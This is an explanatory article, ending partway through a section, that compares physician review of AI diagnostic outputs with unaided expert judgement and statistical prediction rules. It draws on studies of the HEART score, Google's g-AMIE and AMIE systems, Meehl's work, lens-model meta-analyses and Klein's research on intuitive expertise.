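# Human review of AI outputs compared with unaided expert judgement

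## What is being compared

Human review of AI outputs is the practice of having a person check what an AI system produces before anyone acts on it. In medicine, regulations around the world make a licensed professional answerable for diagnoses and treatment plans, and in criminal courts a judge still decides even when given a computed risk score. The practice assumes that an expert will notice when the output is wrong. Psychologists have tested experts for most of a century, but mostly on a different task, in which experts and a simple formula each predict an outcome from the facts of a case. The formulas usually did as well as the experts or better, and Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, put their average advantage at about 10%. This result may not carry over to an expert who checks a machine's work, so the two tasks need to be compared.

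### One patient, four arrangements

A hypothetical 58-year-old smoker comes to an emergency department with chest pain, and someone must decide whether to send him home. His description of the pain raises moderate suspicion of a heart problem. His electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) is normal, and so is his level of troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle. His wife says he has never agreed to see a doctor before.

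The physician can decide alone. She talks to the patient, reads the results and reaches a conclusion without a formula or an AI output. This is unaided expert judgement. If she informally combines everything into one overall verdict, as most physicians do, it is also a holistic judgement, which emergency physicians call gestalt.

A points score can also make the decision. The HEART score gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five items: history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. A total of 0 to 3 means discharge, 4 to 6 means observation in hospital, and 7 to 10 means prompt invasive treatment. The smoker gets 1 for his history, 0 for the ECG, 1 for being between 45 and 65, 1 for having one or two risk factors and 0 for troponin. His total is 3, so he goes home. HEART is a statistical rule, meaning a fixed procedure that turns recorded facts about a case into a prediction. The term "statistical"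 is used loosely here, because HEART's designers relied on clinical experience alone. HEART is also an example of structured scoring, in which someone rates named features separately and a fixed formula combines the ratings.

In a third arrangement, the physician sees the score and may overrule it. Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues (2017) tested this in nine Dutch hospitals in 2013 and 2014, in *Effect of Using the HEART Score in Patients With Chest Pain*. Physicians calculated the score, received its recommendation and could still admit a patient with a low total. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. The wife's remark might prompt one because it is private information, meaning a fact the physician knows that is not an input to the rule.

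Finally, an AI system might already have interviewed the man by text and written up its conclusions. The physician is then a reviewer, a person who sees an AI's output and accepts, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, g-AMIE, which they built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. It questions the patient, then drafts a clinical note with a diagnosis and a plan, plus a message to the patient. The overseeing physician, who has not met the patient, reads the note beside the transcript, makes any edits she wants, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. In the study, actors played the patients in all 60 cases, working from scripts.

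### Gathering facts and combining them

To reach a decision, someone has to gather the facts, and someone or something has to combine them into a conclusion. The classic comparisons between experts and rules concern only the combining. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, start from a given set of data about a person and ask which method combines it better.

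A difference in accuracy doesn't show whether the clinician or the formula combines information better if the two use unrelated facts or judge different people. The literature review therefore included only comparisons on the same individuals. It excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict the hard cases while the formula had to predict every case. It also required both sides to have the same information, or one side's information to be a subset of the other's. In the included studies, the clinician never had less information than the formula and usually had more. This extra information may explain why a clinician was more accurate than the formula, but not why one was less accurate.

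The rule still depends on human judgement. "Moderately suspicious" is a physician's opinion, recorded as a 1 on a form, and the total is only as accurate as the entries. One of the 715 low-risk patients in the Dutch trial died within six weeks, of unknown cause. Poldervaart and colleagues note that the patient's recorded score of 3 should have been 4, because the patient was over 65 and had once had a stroke.

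An AI system like g-AMIE both collects information about a case and interprets it. Its interviews covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms that examiners had listed for the cases, more than early-career physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants covered under the same restrictions. A physician who interviews the patient can ask about the remaining symptoms, but a reviewer has to notice that they are missing from the transcript before she can order a follow-up. In the classic studies, the expert had at least as much information about the case as the formula used. The reviewer of g-AMIE is at a disadvantage because, apart from her general medical experience, she has at most the information the system had.

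### Scoring the decisions

Suppose 200 patients arrive with chest pain, and ten of them are having a heart attack. One hospital uses a points score to decide whom to admit. Another has a rule to send everyone home.

| | Points score | Everyone goes home |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, kept in | 9 | 0 |
| Heart attack, sent home | 1 | 10 |
| No heart attack, kept in | 38 | 0 |
| No heart attack, sent home | 152 | 190 |
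| Accuracy | 80.5% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 0% |
| Specificity | 80% | 100% |
| Area under the curve | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct. The useless rule comes out ahead on this measure because 95% of the patients are well and it is right about all of them. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom a rule picks out, and the useless rule picks out none. Specificity is the share of well patients whom a rule leaves alone. The same problem arises in the courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores for defendants and offenders, point out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

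Prevalence is the share of cases that contain the thing being looked for, and it also affects how likely a positive result is to be correct. Of the 47 patients kept in because of their points score, nine (19%) are having a heart attack. If 60 of the 200 patients were having one, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 54 heart attacks among 82 patients kept in, or 66%.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold for calling a result positive. Visser, Wolthuis and colleagues, in *HEART score and clinical gestalt have similar diagnostic accuracy for diagnosing ACS*, followed 255 chest-pain patients at a Dutch hospital in 2012 and 2013. Of these, 75 had an acute coronary syndrome (ACS), which is a heart attack or an unstable blood supply to the heart that threatens to cause one. If a HEART score of 4 or more counts as positive, sensitivity in their data is 93% and specificity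 works out to 44%. With a threshold of 7, specificity rises to 90% and sensitivity falls to about 52%. The right threshold can't be determined from the data alone, because it depends on how many unnecessary nights in hospital one would accept to avoid missing a heart attack. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi accordingly treat the choice as a question of values.

The area under the curve (AUC, or c-statistic) avoids the choice of a line by summarizing performance over all possible lines. It is the chance that the rule ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen well one, with ties counting half. The ten ill and 190 well patients in the table form 1,900 pairs. The points score ranks 1,368 of them correctly and ties on 494, so its AUC is 0.85. Sending everyone home ties on every pair, so its AUC is 0.50, the same as a coin toss.

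A rule can rank patients well but misstate their risks. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated rule assigns a 10% risk, about one in ten will turn out to be ill. Halving every stated risk would ruin the rule's calibration but leave its AUC unchanged. People can also be poorly calibrated. In the g-AMIE study, the early-career physicians were usually more confident in their diagnoses and plans than the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but independent raters did not find the physicians' work more complete.

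### What counts as the right answer

All these measures depend on knowing which patients were ill. The reference standard is the later outcome, test or panel of experts used to determine that.

Researchers can check a prediction about chest pain by waiting to see what happens to the patient. Poldervaart and colleagues counted heart attacks, deaths, procedures to open or bypass arteries and a few related findings over the next six weeks, and had two cardiologists classify the events without knowing the patient's score. This is about as firm as reference standards get, though some of those events are procedures that doctors choose to do, and doctors look harder at patients they have already admitted. Visser and colleagues note another weakness. Troponin and the ECG feed into the score, the physician's impression and the definition of a heart attack, so both the score and the physician may look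 more accurate than they are. The reference standard is worse in a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, in which psychiatric staff forecast how patients would do and a staff meeting later rated how they had done. Grove and Meehl suspect that the forecasts influenced the ratings. Outcomes are also hard to measure in court cases, because a record of rearrest reflects police activity as well as crime, and nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

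A treatment plan often has no later outcome to check it against. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) therefore had to use a weaker standard for treatment plans than for diagnoses. Between April and November 2025, their system AMIE, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, interviewed 100 patients of a Boston clinic before urgent care visits. The researchers checked AMIE's list of possible diagnoses against each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit, and the list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Nobody carried out AMIE's treatment plans, because neither patients nor physicians saw them. Instead, three clinicians graded AMIE's and the physicians' plans without knowing which came from AMIE. They found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but judged the physicians' plans more practical and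 cost-effective.

Such grades are useful, but they are opinions, and graders who share a bad habit with the physicians will mark it as correct. Even the more objective half of the trial is a little less reliable than it looks, because the treating physicians had received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the visit, and it may have influenced what they wrote in the chart.

A drafted letter to a patient falls somewhere in between. A grader can check an invented drug allergy against the record, but competent physicians will disagree about whether the letter is too long or puts the worrying part too late. Much reviewing involves such judgements. In Vedadi and colleagues' study, the overseeing physicians often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for instance by deleting its justification of the diagnosis. It is hard to say whether a deletion like that corrects an error or reflects a preference, and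 anyone counting "errors caught" has to decide which it is.

### Three questions about a rule

Researchers can ask three questions about a rule: whether it predicts well, whether it does better than the expert, and whether the expert decides better with it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi base their review on this distinction because the answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others. The HEART score illustrates this, since researchers have studied all three questions about it.

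The HEART score had an AUC of 0.81 in the 255 patients, and *Predictive Performance of the HEART Score for Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2026) also reports a high ability to tell ill patients from well ones. But the score did not clearly outperform the physicians, whose own ratings of each patient as low, intermediate or high risk had an AUC of 0.79. Chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.13). The same physician recorded both the rating and the score, so each may have influenced the other.

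The score had good predictive power and did about as well as the experts, but it made little difference when physicians used it in a trial. Care with the score was safe. Within six weeks, 18.9% of patients had a cardiac event, against 22.2% under usual care, and after statistical adjustment the difference stayed within the margin that the researchers had set in advance. Physicians discharged 34.8% of patients within four hours, against 30.9% before, but adjustment shrank that difference to 0.7 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. One likely reason is that they overrode the recommendation for 41% of low-risk patients, by keeping them longer or testing them further. They gave no reason for more than half of these overrides and cited intuition for another quarter. The usual-care physicians were not strictly unaided, as they could consult other risk scores.

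A rule that is slightly worse than the expert might still help her if it goes wrong on different patients. HEART and the physicians were about equally accurate, but they agreed only weakly on who was at risk. Of the 79 patients whom physicians rated low risk, only 45 had a low HEART score. The two together could therefore do better than either alone. Whether they would depends on how well the physician can tell which of the two is wrong about a given patient, and neither AUC measures that ability.

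An AI output that a physician has reviewed can be compared with what she would have decided alone or with what the AI produced before she edited it, and it may be better than one but not the other. Compared with the unedited notes, physicians' edits to g-AMIE's notes failed to improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of scenarios, partly because some diagnoses needed no improvement. It is more troubling that the physicians who graded the diagnoses judged that the edits had made them worse in 21.7% of scenarios.

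People who accept all of these findings still disagree about who should decide. Some think a rule's output should stand as the decision wherever the rule has matched or beaten the experts. Others would give the expert the last word because she sees things the rule doesn't include, like the wife's remark. A third view is that checking a finished assessment is a different task from judging a patient, and that the value of checking depends on how many wrong outputs the reviewer corrects and how many correct ones she makes wrong.

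## The case for letting the rule decide

The first of these views took its lasting form in 1954, when Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether an expert or a formula should combine the facts of a case. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with making that question central to applied psychology and with treating clinicians' reasoning fairly.

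The position hardened as studies accumulated. By the 1990s Meehl and his fellow psychologists William Grove, Robyn Dawes and David Faust held that where a formula had proved at least as accurate as the experts, it should make the prediction and the experts should not alter the result. Grove and Meehl even wrote that many clinicians were behaving unethically. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) still want experts to observe and record the facts, and to propose new variables when a formula seems to be missing something. The experts give up only the final step of turning the facts into a verdict.

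### The early comparisons

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of is a 1928 parole study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, which covered 3,000 offenders from three Illinois prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each offender, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. They were slightly more accurate than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much less accurate at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, while the count gave a forecast for everyone. The result favours the count, but less clearly than the study's standing in the literature suggests. Because of the undecided cases, the study might not have qualified for Grove's later review.

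In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from two numbers, an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors had both numbers, as well as interest and personality inventories, further test scores, a preliminary interviewer's notes and an eight-page form on matters such as hobbies and siblings. They also interviewed each student before classes began. The two methods were about equally accurate for women, but the equation did better for men, accounting for 8% more of the variation in grades.

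The gap was far larger in the 1941 study of electroshock therapy, even though the staff may have influenced the outcome ratings. Wittman scored patients on 30 items, weighting each by the importance earlier studies had given it. Across the 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. Some of the items were hardly objective; one was whether the patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic". The psychiatrists routinely made inferences of this kind, but the scale was better at combining them.

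In 1954 Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a formula. By his count, the formula equalled or beat the clinicians in all but one, and a later correction of that study's statistics changed its result to a tie.

### What the larger reviews found

Meehl's book prompted many new studies, which Grove, Zald and colleagues collected in a review. They included only studies published in English since the 1920s that predicted health-related matters or human behaviour, applied both methods to the same people, and reported a numerical accuracy for each method. That left 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons. The reviewers used the median difference within each study, so a study with dozens of comparisons counted once.

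They also counted a result as decisive only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57 with the outcome. (A correlation of 0 means forecasts and outcomes are unrelated, and 1 means they line up perfectly.) Grove and Meehl report that, by this standard, 64 studies (47%) favoured the formula, 64 (47%) were roughly even and eight (6%) favoured the clinician.

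Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians do better, but the eight studies that favoured clinicians came from no particular field or profession. They think the most likely explanation is chance combined with the extra information that clinicians often had. If neither method were better, the 72 decisive studies should have split about evenly, but 64 favoured the rule and only 8 favoured the clinicians.

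The 64 even results are harder to interpret. Grove and Meehl would count them for the formula, because a formula is usually cheaper than a professional's time, and the formula then comes out ahead in 94% of the studies. Without the cost argument, it was clearly better in slightly under half. That is still a striking record for a procedure that can be as crude as adding up checkmarks, but it doesn't show that experts are usually worse.

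*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only predictions by mental health practitioners. It drew 92 effects from 67 studies spanning 56 years. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than practitioners overall, and 13% more accurate in the most stringent set of studies, which supplied 48 of the effects. The size of the advantage varied with what was being predicted, where the data were gathered, the type of formula and the amount of information available. The two reviews probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it might appear.

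### Admissions, loans and parole

Dawes tested the policy on his own department's graduate admissions. In 1971 he reported that formulas, even ones using a single variable such as grade-point average, predicted success in graduate school better than the admissions committee, which had much more information about each applicant. He also found that a cut-off on the formula would have removed 55% of the applicants the committee rejected, without removing anyone it had accepted.

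Before letting the cut-off stand, he tested it on the next year's applicants. He told his colleagues at the University of Oregon that they would see only applicants who had passed the screen, but he secretly included any who had failed it and seemed to have some special strength. Dawes and colleagues report that nobody noticed, and nobody rated these applicants highly enough to give them a chance of admission. For each of them, there was a higher scorer with a comparable strength.

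This is good evidence that the committee was wasting its time on those files. It doesn't show that the rejected applicants would have done badly, because the test used the committee's own opinion as its standard. The evidence on accuracy is the earlier finding about success in graduate school.

Loan officers came closer to matching a formula. In a 1976 study, they saw financial information on 60 firms, half of which had gone bankrupt within three years. They classified 74% of the firms correctly, compared with 82% for a statistical method.

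Parole interviewers in Pennsylvania predicted outcomes much less accurately than a simple formula. They interviewed 1,035 prisoners in 1977 and 1978, and the parole board followed their recommendation in all but one of the 743 cases it finally decided. About a quarter of those released failed within a year, by the board's own definition. None of the interviewers' ratings correlated above 0.06 with these outcomes. A formula based on facts the interviewers also knew (the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of prison rule violations) had a correlation of 0.22.

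The study could follow only the prisoners whom the board released, so an interviewer might object that the ratings had already kept the worst risks in prison. Excluding the prisoners who were denied parole would weaken a real correlation, but it seems unlikely to have eliminated one, since the board granted parole in 85% of cases. Dawes and colleagues reply more generally that objections of this sort require a new excuse for every study, while the pattern across studies stays the same.

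### Where the expert's accuracy goes

To explain the pattern, researchers often use the lens model, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. An expert can't see the outcome directly. She sees cues, such as test results or past convictions, each of which is related to the outcome to some degree. Researchers fit two formulas to the same cues. One predicts the outcome, and the other predicts what the expert will say about it. Both are linear, meaning that they multiply each cue by a weight and add up the results. The lens model equation, published in 1964, then splits the expert's accuracy into parts:

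**achievement = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)**

- *Achievement* is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the outcomes.
- *G*, or knowledge, is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the expert weights the cues roughly as the outcome formula does.
- *Rₑ*, or predictability, is the correlation between the outcome formula's predictions and the actual outcomes. It shows how far a linear formula can get with these cues.
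- *Rₛ*, or consistency, is the correlation between the expert's actual judgements and the formula that imitates them.
- *C*, or unmodelled knowledge, is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive when the expert uses something real that the linear formulas don't capture, such as an unrecorded fact or a meaningful combination of cues.

If an expert has knowledge of 0.9, consistency of 0.7 and no unmodelled knowledge, her achievement on a problem with predictability of 0.8 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. Applying her own weights the same way every time would raise her consistency to 1 and her achievement to 0.72. Perfect knowledge would then add only 0.08, so most of her shortfall from the maximum of 0.80 comes from treating similar cases differently.

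In their working paper *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) gathered the values of these terms from 78 papers, covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgements. The published version (2008) covers 249 environments. Average achievement in the working paper was 0.55. The table gives the averages of the other terms for everyone, and separately for the people Karelaia and Hogarth classed as experts and as novices.

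| | All | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (G) | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Predictability (Rₑ) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Consistency (Rₛ) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Unmodelled knowledge (C) | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

"Consistency" is a slightly unfair name for the third row. An expert who always applied the same complicated rule, in which one cue mattered only when another was present, would score low on it without ever contradicting herself. The evidence against the experts is that their consistency was below 1 and C was also small, which means that most of what they did beyond the linear formula was unrelated to the outcome.

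Karelaia and Hogarth's data don't support the stronger claim by Dawes and colleagues that this leftover part of judgement has nothing to do with accuracy. C averaged 0.17 among experts. It was 0.13 where judges had to find or interpret the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 where researchers supplied them. Some judges evidently knew things that the researchers hadn't recorded.

### Experts against novices

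Karelaia and Hogarth found no significant difference between experts and novices in achievement, meaning the accuracy of their judgements. The experts had a lower knowledge score, but they were working on less predictable problems. After adjusting for that and for unmodelled knowledge, the researchers found that expertise had no effect on knowledge or achievement, and a positive effect on consistency that was too small to raise achievement. Most of the environments were laboratory tasks, and the two groups were often judging different things, so the finding compares group averages rather than performance on the same tasks.

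Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013), excluded studies that let people learn from feedback during the task, reasoning that professionals seldom get any. Across the remaining 49 tasks, average achievement was 0.37 for experts and 0.40 for students. After correction for measurement error and similar flaws, the figures were 0.47 and 0.46. The corrected figures slightly overstate how well both groups perform in practice, because part of the correction removes the judges' own unreliability, which still affects real decisions about patients.

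The results vary by field. Experts did better than students in education (0.57 against 0.33, before correction) and worse in business (0.36 against 0.63) and psychology (0.10 against 0.26). Some of these averages rest on two to four tasks, too few for firm conclusions about those fields, but the data do rule out a large, general advantage for experience. Grove and Meehl reached a similar view from the 136 studies, in which neither years of training nor experience made much difference to how clinicians fared against formulas.

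Dawes and colleagues suggest that experience doesn't help more because experts get too little feedback. Few clinical psychologists look up their clients years later and compare what happened with a written record of what they predicted. Without that record, people tend to remember their forecasts as closer to the outcome than they were. Experts can also usually explain a case once they know how it ended, by picking out the facts that fit, and it is easy to mistake this for an ability to predict. They don't see the many people with the same history for whom things turned out differently. An expert who collects more facts may also pick up irrelevant ones, which can sway her judgement, whereas a formula leaves them out.

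Following up individual cases, however, is probably not enough to improve judgement. In studies where people practised a task, their achievement rose by 0.18 on average, but Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that the improvement came from telling them the outcome of each case. People learned more when researchers told them how the cues were actually related to the outcome. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a judgement was sound, because chance also affects outcomes. A parolee may reoffend, for example, even if the decision to release them was sound. To learn from outcomes, someone has to combine them across many cases, and they then have most of what they need to build a formula.

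### Why crude weights are good enough

Dawes showed in the 1970s that formulas mostly don't need finely tuned weights, which makes them easier to build and harder to get wrong. He called a linear formula "improper" if its weights were not the statistically best ones for the data, and argued that such formulas can still predict well as long as each cue counts in the right direction. Burgess's tally was an improper formula because every fact counted the same.

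A made-up example shows how little the weights can matter. Suppose that three cues are measured on the same scale, that each pair has a correlation of 0.5, and that the best formula weights them 3, 2 and 1 and has a correlation of 0.60 with the outcome. If all three cues get a weight of 1 instead, the new formula's predictions have a correlation of 0.98 with those of the best one, so their correlation with the outcome is 0.98 × 0.60, or 0.59. If the best weights are reversed, to 1, 2 and 3, the correlation with the outcome is still 0.55.

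An expert who knew the best weights but applied them with a consistency of 0.8 would reach only 0.48, unless knowledge outside the model made up the difference. This is how a formula with equal weights, or random weights with the right signs, can beat an expert who understands the problem better than the person who wrote the formula.

This result depends on the cues overlapping. If the three cues were unrelated, the backwards weights would give 0.43 instead of 0.55, and the inconsistent expert would do better. Dawes and colleagues argue that overlap is normal in the problems psychologists study, since test scores and school grades, for instance, both reflect ability and motivation. The result would also fail if the cues concealed or reversed one another's effects, which Dawes and colleagues say is rare in these problems.

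In the 136 studies, the formulas that did best against clinicians still had weights estimated from data, and unweighted sums did less well. Dawes's result also makes the experts' knowledge scores less impressive. Any two linear formulas whose weights have the same signs will tend to agree, so a G of 0.8 may mean only that the expert knows which facts point to a good outcome and which to a bad one.

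### Replacing the expert with a model of herself

The formula that imitates an expert can also replace her. Researchers call this bootstrapping. They collect her judgements on a set of cases, fit a formula to them without looking at the outcomes, and use the formula's predictions instead of hers. The formula can be more accurate than the expert, even though everything in it came from her, because it applies her weights consistently. In the equation, its accuracy is G × Rₑ, which averaged 0.64 in Karelaia and Hogarth's data, compared with 0.55 for the people themselves.

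The formula also loses whatever unmodelled knowledge she has. The expert with knowledge of 0.9, predictability of 0.8 and consistency of 0.7 would need a C of about 0.50 to match her own model, which is far more than people typically have. Real experts come closer to matching their models. Based on their averages in the table, they would need a C of about 0.23, and they had 0.17. The equation then gives about 0.48 for the experts and 0.50 for their models, while for novices the gap is about 0.13. Putting averages into the equation is only a rough guide, but Karelaia and Hogarth also found in their own analysis that the models' advantage was larger when the judges had less expertise, when researchers supplied the cues and when the judges had no chance to learn.

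Kaufmann and colleagues report an overall gain of 0.23 for the models after corrections, but this figure compares the models' corrected accuracy of 0.62 with the judges' uncorrected 0.39. The gain is 0.17 if both are corrected and 0.07 if neither is. By field, the uncorrected gain is 0.01 in medicine, where all the judges were experts, and slightly below zero in business.

A model fitted to an expert's judgements seems to be about as accurate as she is, or a little better. This is a weaker claim than the one that made bootstrapping famous, but it still challenges the view that her skill lies in how she weighs the evidence. The stronger case for formulas rests on those fitted to outcomes, which don't reproduce her mistakes about the weights.

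### Objections

The experts in the old studies usually had more information than the formula used, as Sarbin's counsellors did. Critics are therefore mostly wrong when they say that many of these studies were unfair because they showed the experts only the formula's inputs. Dawes and colleagues think the purest test gives both sides identical facts, and they say that formulas have been uniformly superior in such tests. The few exceptions they know of, mainly in medicine, come from studies in which the clinician had more information.

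But more facts on paper don't replace meeting the person. In one of the studies that Dawes and colleagues count in favour of formulas, doctors predicted the course of coronary disease from one-page summaries. Karelaia and Hogarth's data suggest that this setup matters. In tasks with more than three cues, average achievement was 0.62 when people had to find or interpret the cues themselves and 0.46 when researchers supplied them. The tasks also differed in other ways, which may explain part of the gap. Still, experts probably don't do their best work from a summary.

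Dawes and colleagues answer that if clinicians see something useful, someone should write it down and add it to the formula. Even an overall impression can be a variable, and researchers can test whether it predicts anything. In their example from intensive care, a specialist who had examined the patients predicted survival better than a scoring system called APACHE-II, but its successor, APACHE-III, did better than clinical judgement. Adding a fact to the formula can't work if the fact is so rare that there are too few past cases to estimate its weight, and defenders of expert judgement emphasise such facts.

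None of these studies gave the expert less information about the case than the system had, though a reviewer of g-AMIE's notes can be in that position. Dawes and colleagues note that if an expert won with less information, it would be especially strong evidence in the expert's favour, because extra facts couldn't explain the result.

Another worry is that researchers tested some formulas on the same cases they had used to build them. This is a serious flaw, because a formula with enough variables will fit chance patterns in any sample. With 10 useless variables and 51 cases, a formula will on average explain 10/50, or 20%, of the variation by chance. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.45, which is higher than most real formulas in this field achieve.

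Meehl saw the problem of overfitting in 1954 and asked researchers to check a formula on fresh cases, use equal weights or have a very large sample. According to Dawes and colleagues, most later researchers did one of these or applied a statistical correction. Burgess and Wittman avoided the problem because neither had fitted weights to the outcomes. The lens model figures are less secure because many of those studies had only a few dozen judgements per person. Karelaia and Hogarth themselves say that only fresh cases can properly test a model of a judge.

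Dawes and colleagues also answer the objections that statistics don't apply to individuals and that a formula can't adapt when the world changes. If statistics didn't apply to individuals, they say, the 1954 trial of the Salk polio vaccine would have been pointless, since doctors vaccinate individuals. They add that a formula can be re-estimated as new outcomes come in, and that this is easier to do systematically than correcting an expert's habits. Both replies seem right, although the second assumes that someone maintains the formula.

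Others suggest using both methods, as most professionals say they do. Grove and Meehl treat this as dodging the question. Experts and statistics can both contribute ideas, but when the formula predicts failure and the psychiatrist predicts success, the parole board has to act on one or the other. One compromise is to show the expert the formula's answer and let her adjust it. Dawes and colleagues say this was less accurate than the formula alone in the settings where researchers had tried it, though they admit those settings were few.

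The hardest objection to dismiss is that the formulas' average advantage is modest, at 10%, and that their predictions are often poor in absolute terms. Dawes and colleagues put the best correlations for many of these human outcomes at 0.3 or 0.4, which leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained. They attribute this to the nature of human lives, which depend on chance events that an expert can't foresee either, such as which old friends a parolee meets in his first days out of prison.

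A modest gap in accuracy can matter a lot to an institution that makes thousands of decisions. If a parole system with 3,000 cases went from 50% to 60% correct, it would get 300 more right. But nearly half the studies found no real gap, and in those cases the argument for the formula is that it is cheaper. That argument is good if the expert's only job is to make the prediction, but weaker if she has to see the patient anyway, because the formula then saves only the few moments she would have spent deciding.

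## The case for giving the expert the last word

A physician who has to see the patient anyway may notice something that the formula leaves out. People who want her to have the last word can accept that formulas do better on average. They ask only that she be able to overrule the formula in unusual cases, which they think are common enough to matter.

Many of the facts an expert might notice are too rare to go into a formula. Grove and Meehl point out that ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups, so a researcher soon runs out of past cases to fill them. But there are many such rare facts, so the people with at least one of them can add up to a sizeable group.

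A formula also can't detect when it no longer fits the situation. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, list what a formula needs, including the right variables, a reliably measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and circumstances unlikely to change. Even where a formula replaces expert judgement, they want people to keep monitoring its performance. An expert can do some of this monitoring case by case. Some physicians, for example, are good at recognising that a patient fits no familiar category and that they need to search for the diagnosis deliberately.

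The expert is also accountable for the result, which gives her a reason to check it again before she signs. The experts Klein has studied seem less prone to overconfidence than most, and he and Kahneman think this may be partly because overconfidence puts them at personal risk. But accountability can also distort decisions. A physician probably faces more blame for a missed heart attack than for an unnecessary night in hospital, which may help explain why the Dutch physicians kept or tested so many patients they would have sent home had they followed the HEART score.

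### The broken leg

The best-known example for this view comes from Meehl, who was arguing for the other side. A sociologist's formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. If the sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is immobile in a hip cast, nobody would stick with the 84% prediction.

The cast justifies overriding the prediction because it is strong evidence. An 84% chance means odds of about five to one, so a new fact should reverse the prediction only if it is more than five times as common among people who stay home as among those who go. A hip cast easily meets that threshold. If the professor had instead complained of being tired, and tiredness were twice as common among those who stay home, his chance of going would still be 72%.

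The cast is also missing from the formula. An expert who overrides the formula because of a fact it already includes is counting that fact twice. The cast is missing because hip casts are rare. If many people wore them, the sociologist could add them to the formula and would no longer need an observer.

The last requirement, reliable recognition, is harder to meet when the decisive fact is rare. Suppose the formula gives 1,000 people an 84% chance of going, and ten of them have a hidden injury that will keep them at home. An observer spots all ten but also mistakenly sees an injury in 2% of the others, or about 20 people, so she overrides the formula about 30 times. She is right about the ten injured people and about three others who would have stayed home anyway, but wrong about the remaining 17. The formula alone would have made fewer mistakes.

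Grove and Meehl make roughly this reply to clinicians and parole boards. Anyone can see a hip cast, and everyone knows how it affects mobility. But when a board member senses that a prisoner has changed, both the change and its effect on reoffending are uncertain. Grove and Meehl think experts deceive themselves when they compare such impressions to a broken leg.

Another argument against letting experts override a formula is arithmetical. The expert and the formula are equally accurate where they agree, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If experts were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate than the formula overall. They aren't, so their departures from the formula can't usually be right.

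The arithmetic is sound, but it covers every disagreement, and many of these, as Grove and Meehl concede, have nothing to do with broken legs. An expert may differ from the formula because she weights the same facts badly or inconsistently, and these errors could hide a smaller number of good overrides. Suppose she disagrees with the formula in 200 cases. In 40 of them she has seen something like a broken leg, and she is right in 36. The other 160 come from ordinary inconsistency, and she is right in 56. Following her in all 200 cases would produce 16 more errors than following the formula, while following her only in the 40 would produce 32 fewer.

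Grove and Meehl knew of no study that separated the two kinds of disagreement, and they considered this a very important question for research. They wrote that if research showed that broken-leg overrides help, clinicians should learn that they generally do worse than the formula and should override it only when the reason is very clear. That would give the expert the last word in only a few cases.

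### Firefighters, nurses and two conditions for skill

The psychologist Gary Klein studies experts at work, and his research gives a more favourable picture of them. In the 1980s he and his colleagues asked how fire commanders make good decisions with no time to compare alternatives. The commanders usually considered only one option, though the researchers had expected them to weigh up two. A commander recognised the type of fire from past experience, thought of a plausible action and imagined carrying it out. If he foresaw a problem, he adjusted the plan, and he moved on to another plan only if he couldn't fix the first.

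Other researchers studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first explain how they knew. The researchers questioned them closely about particular incidents and found a set of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers turned into a training programme.

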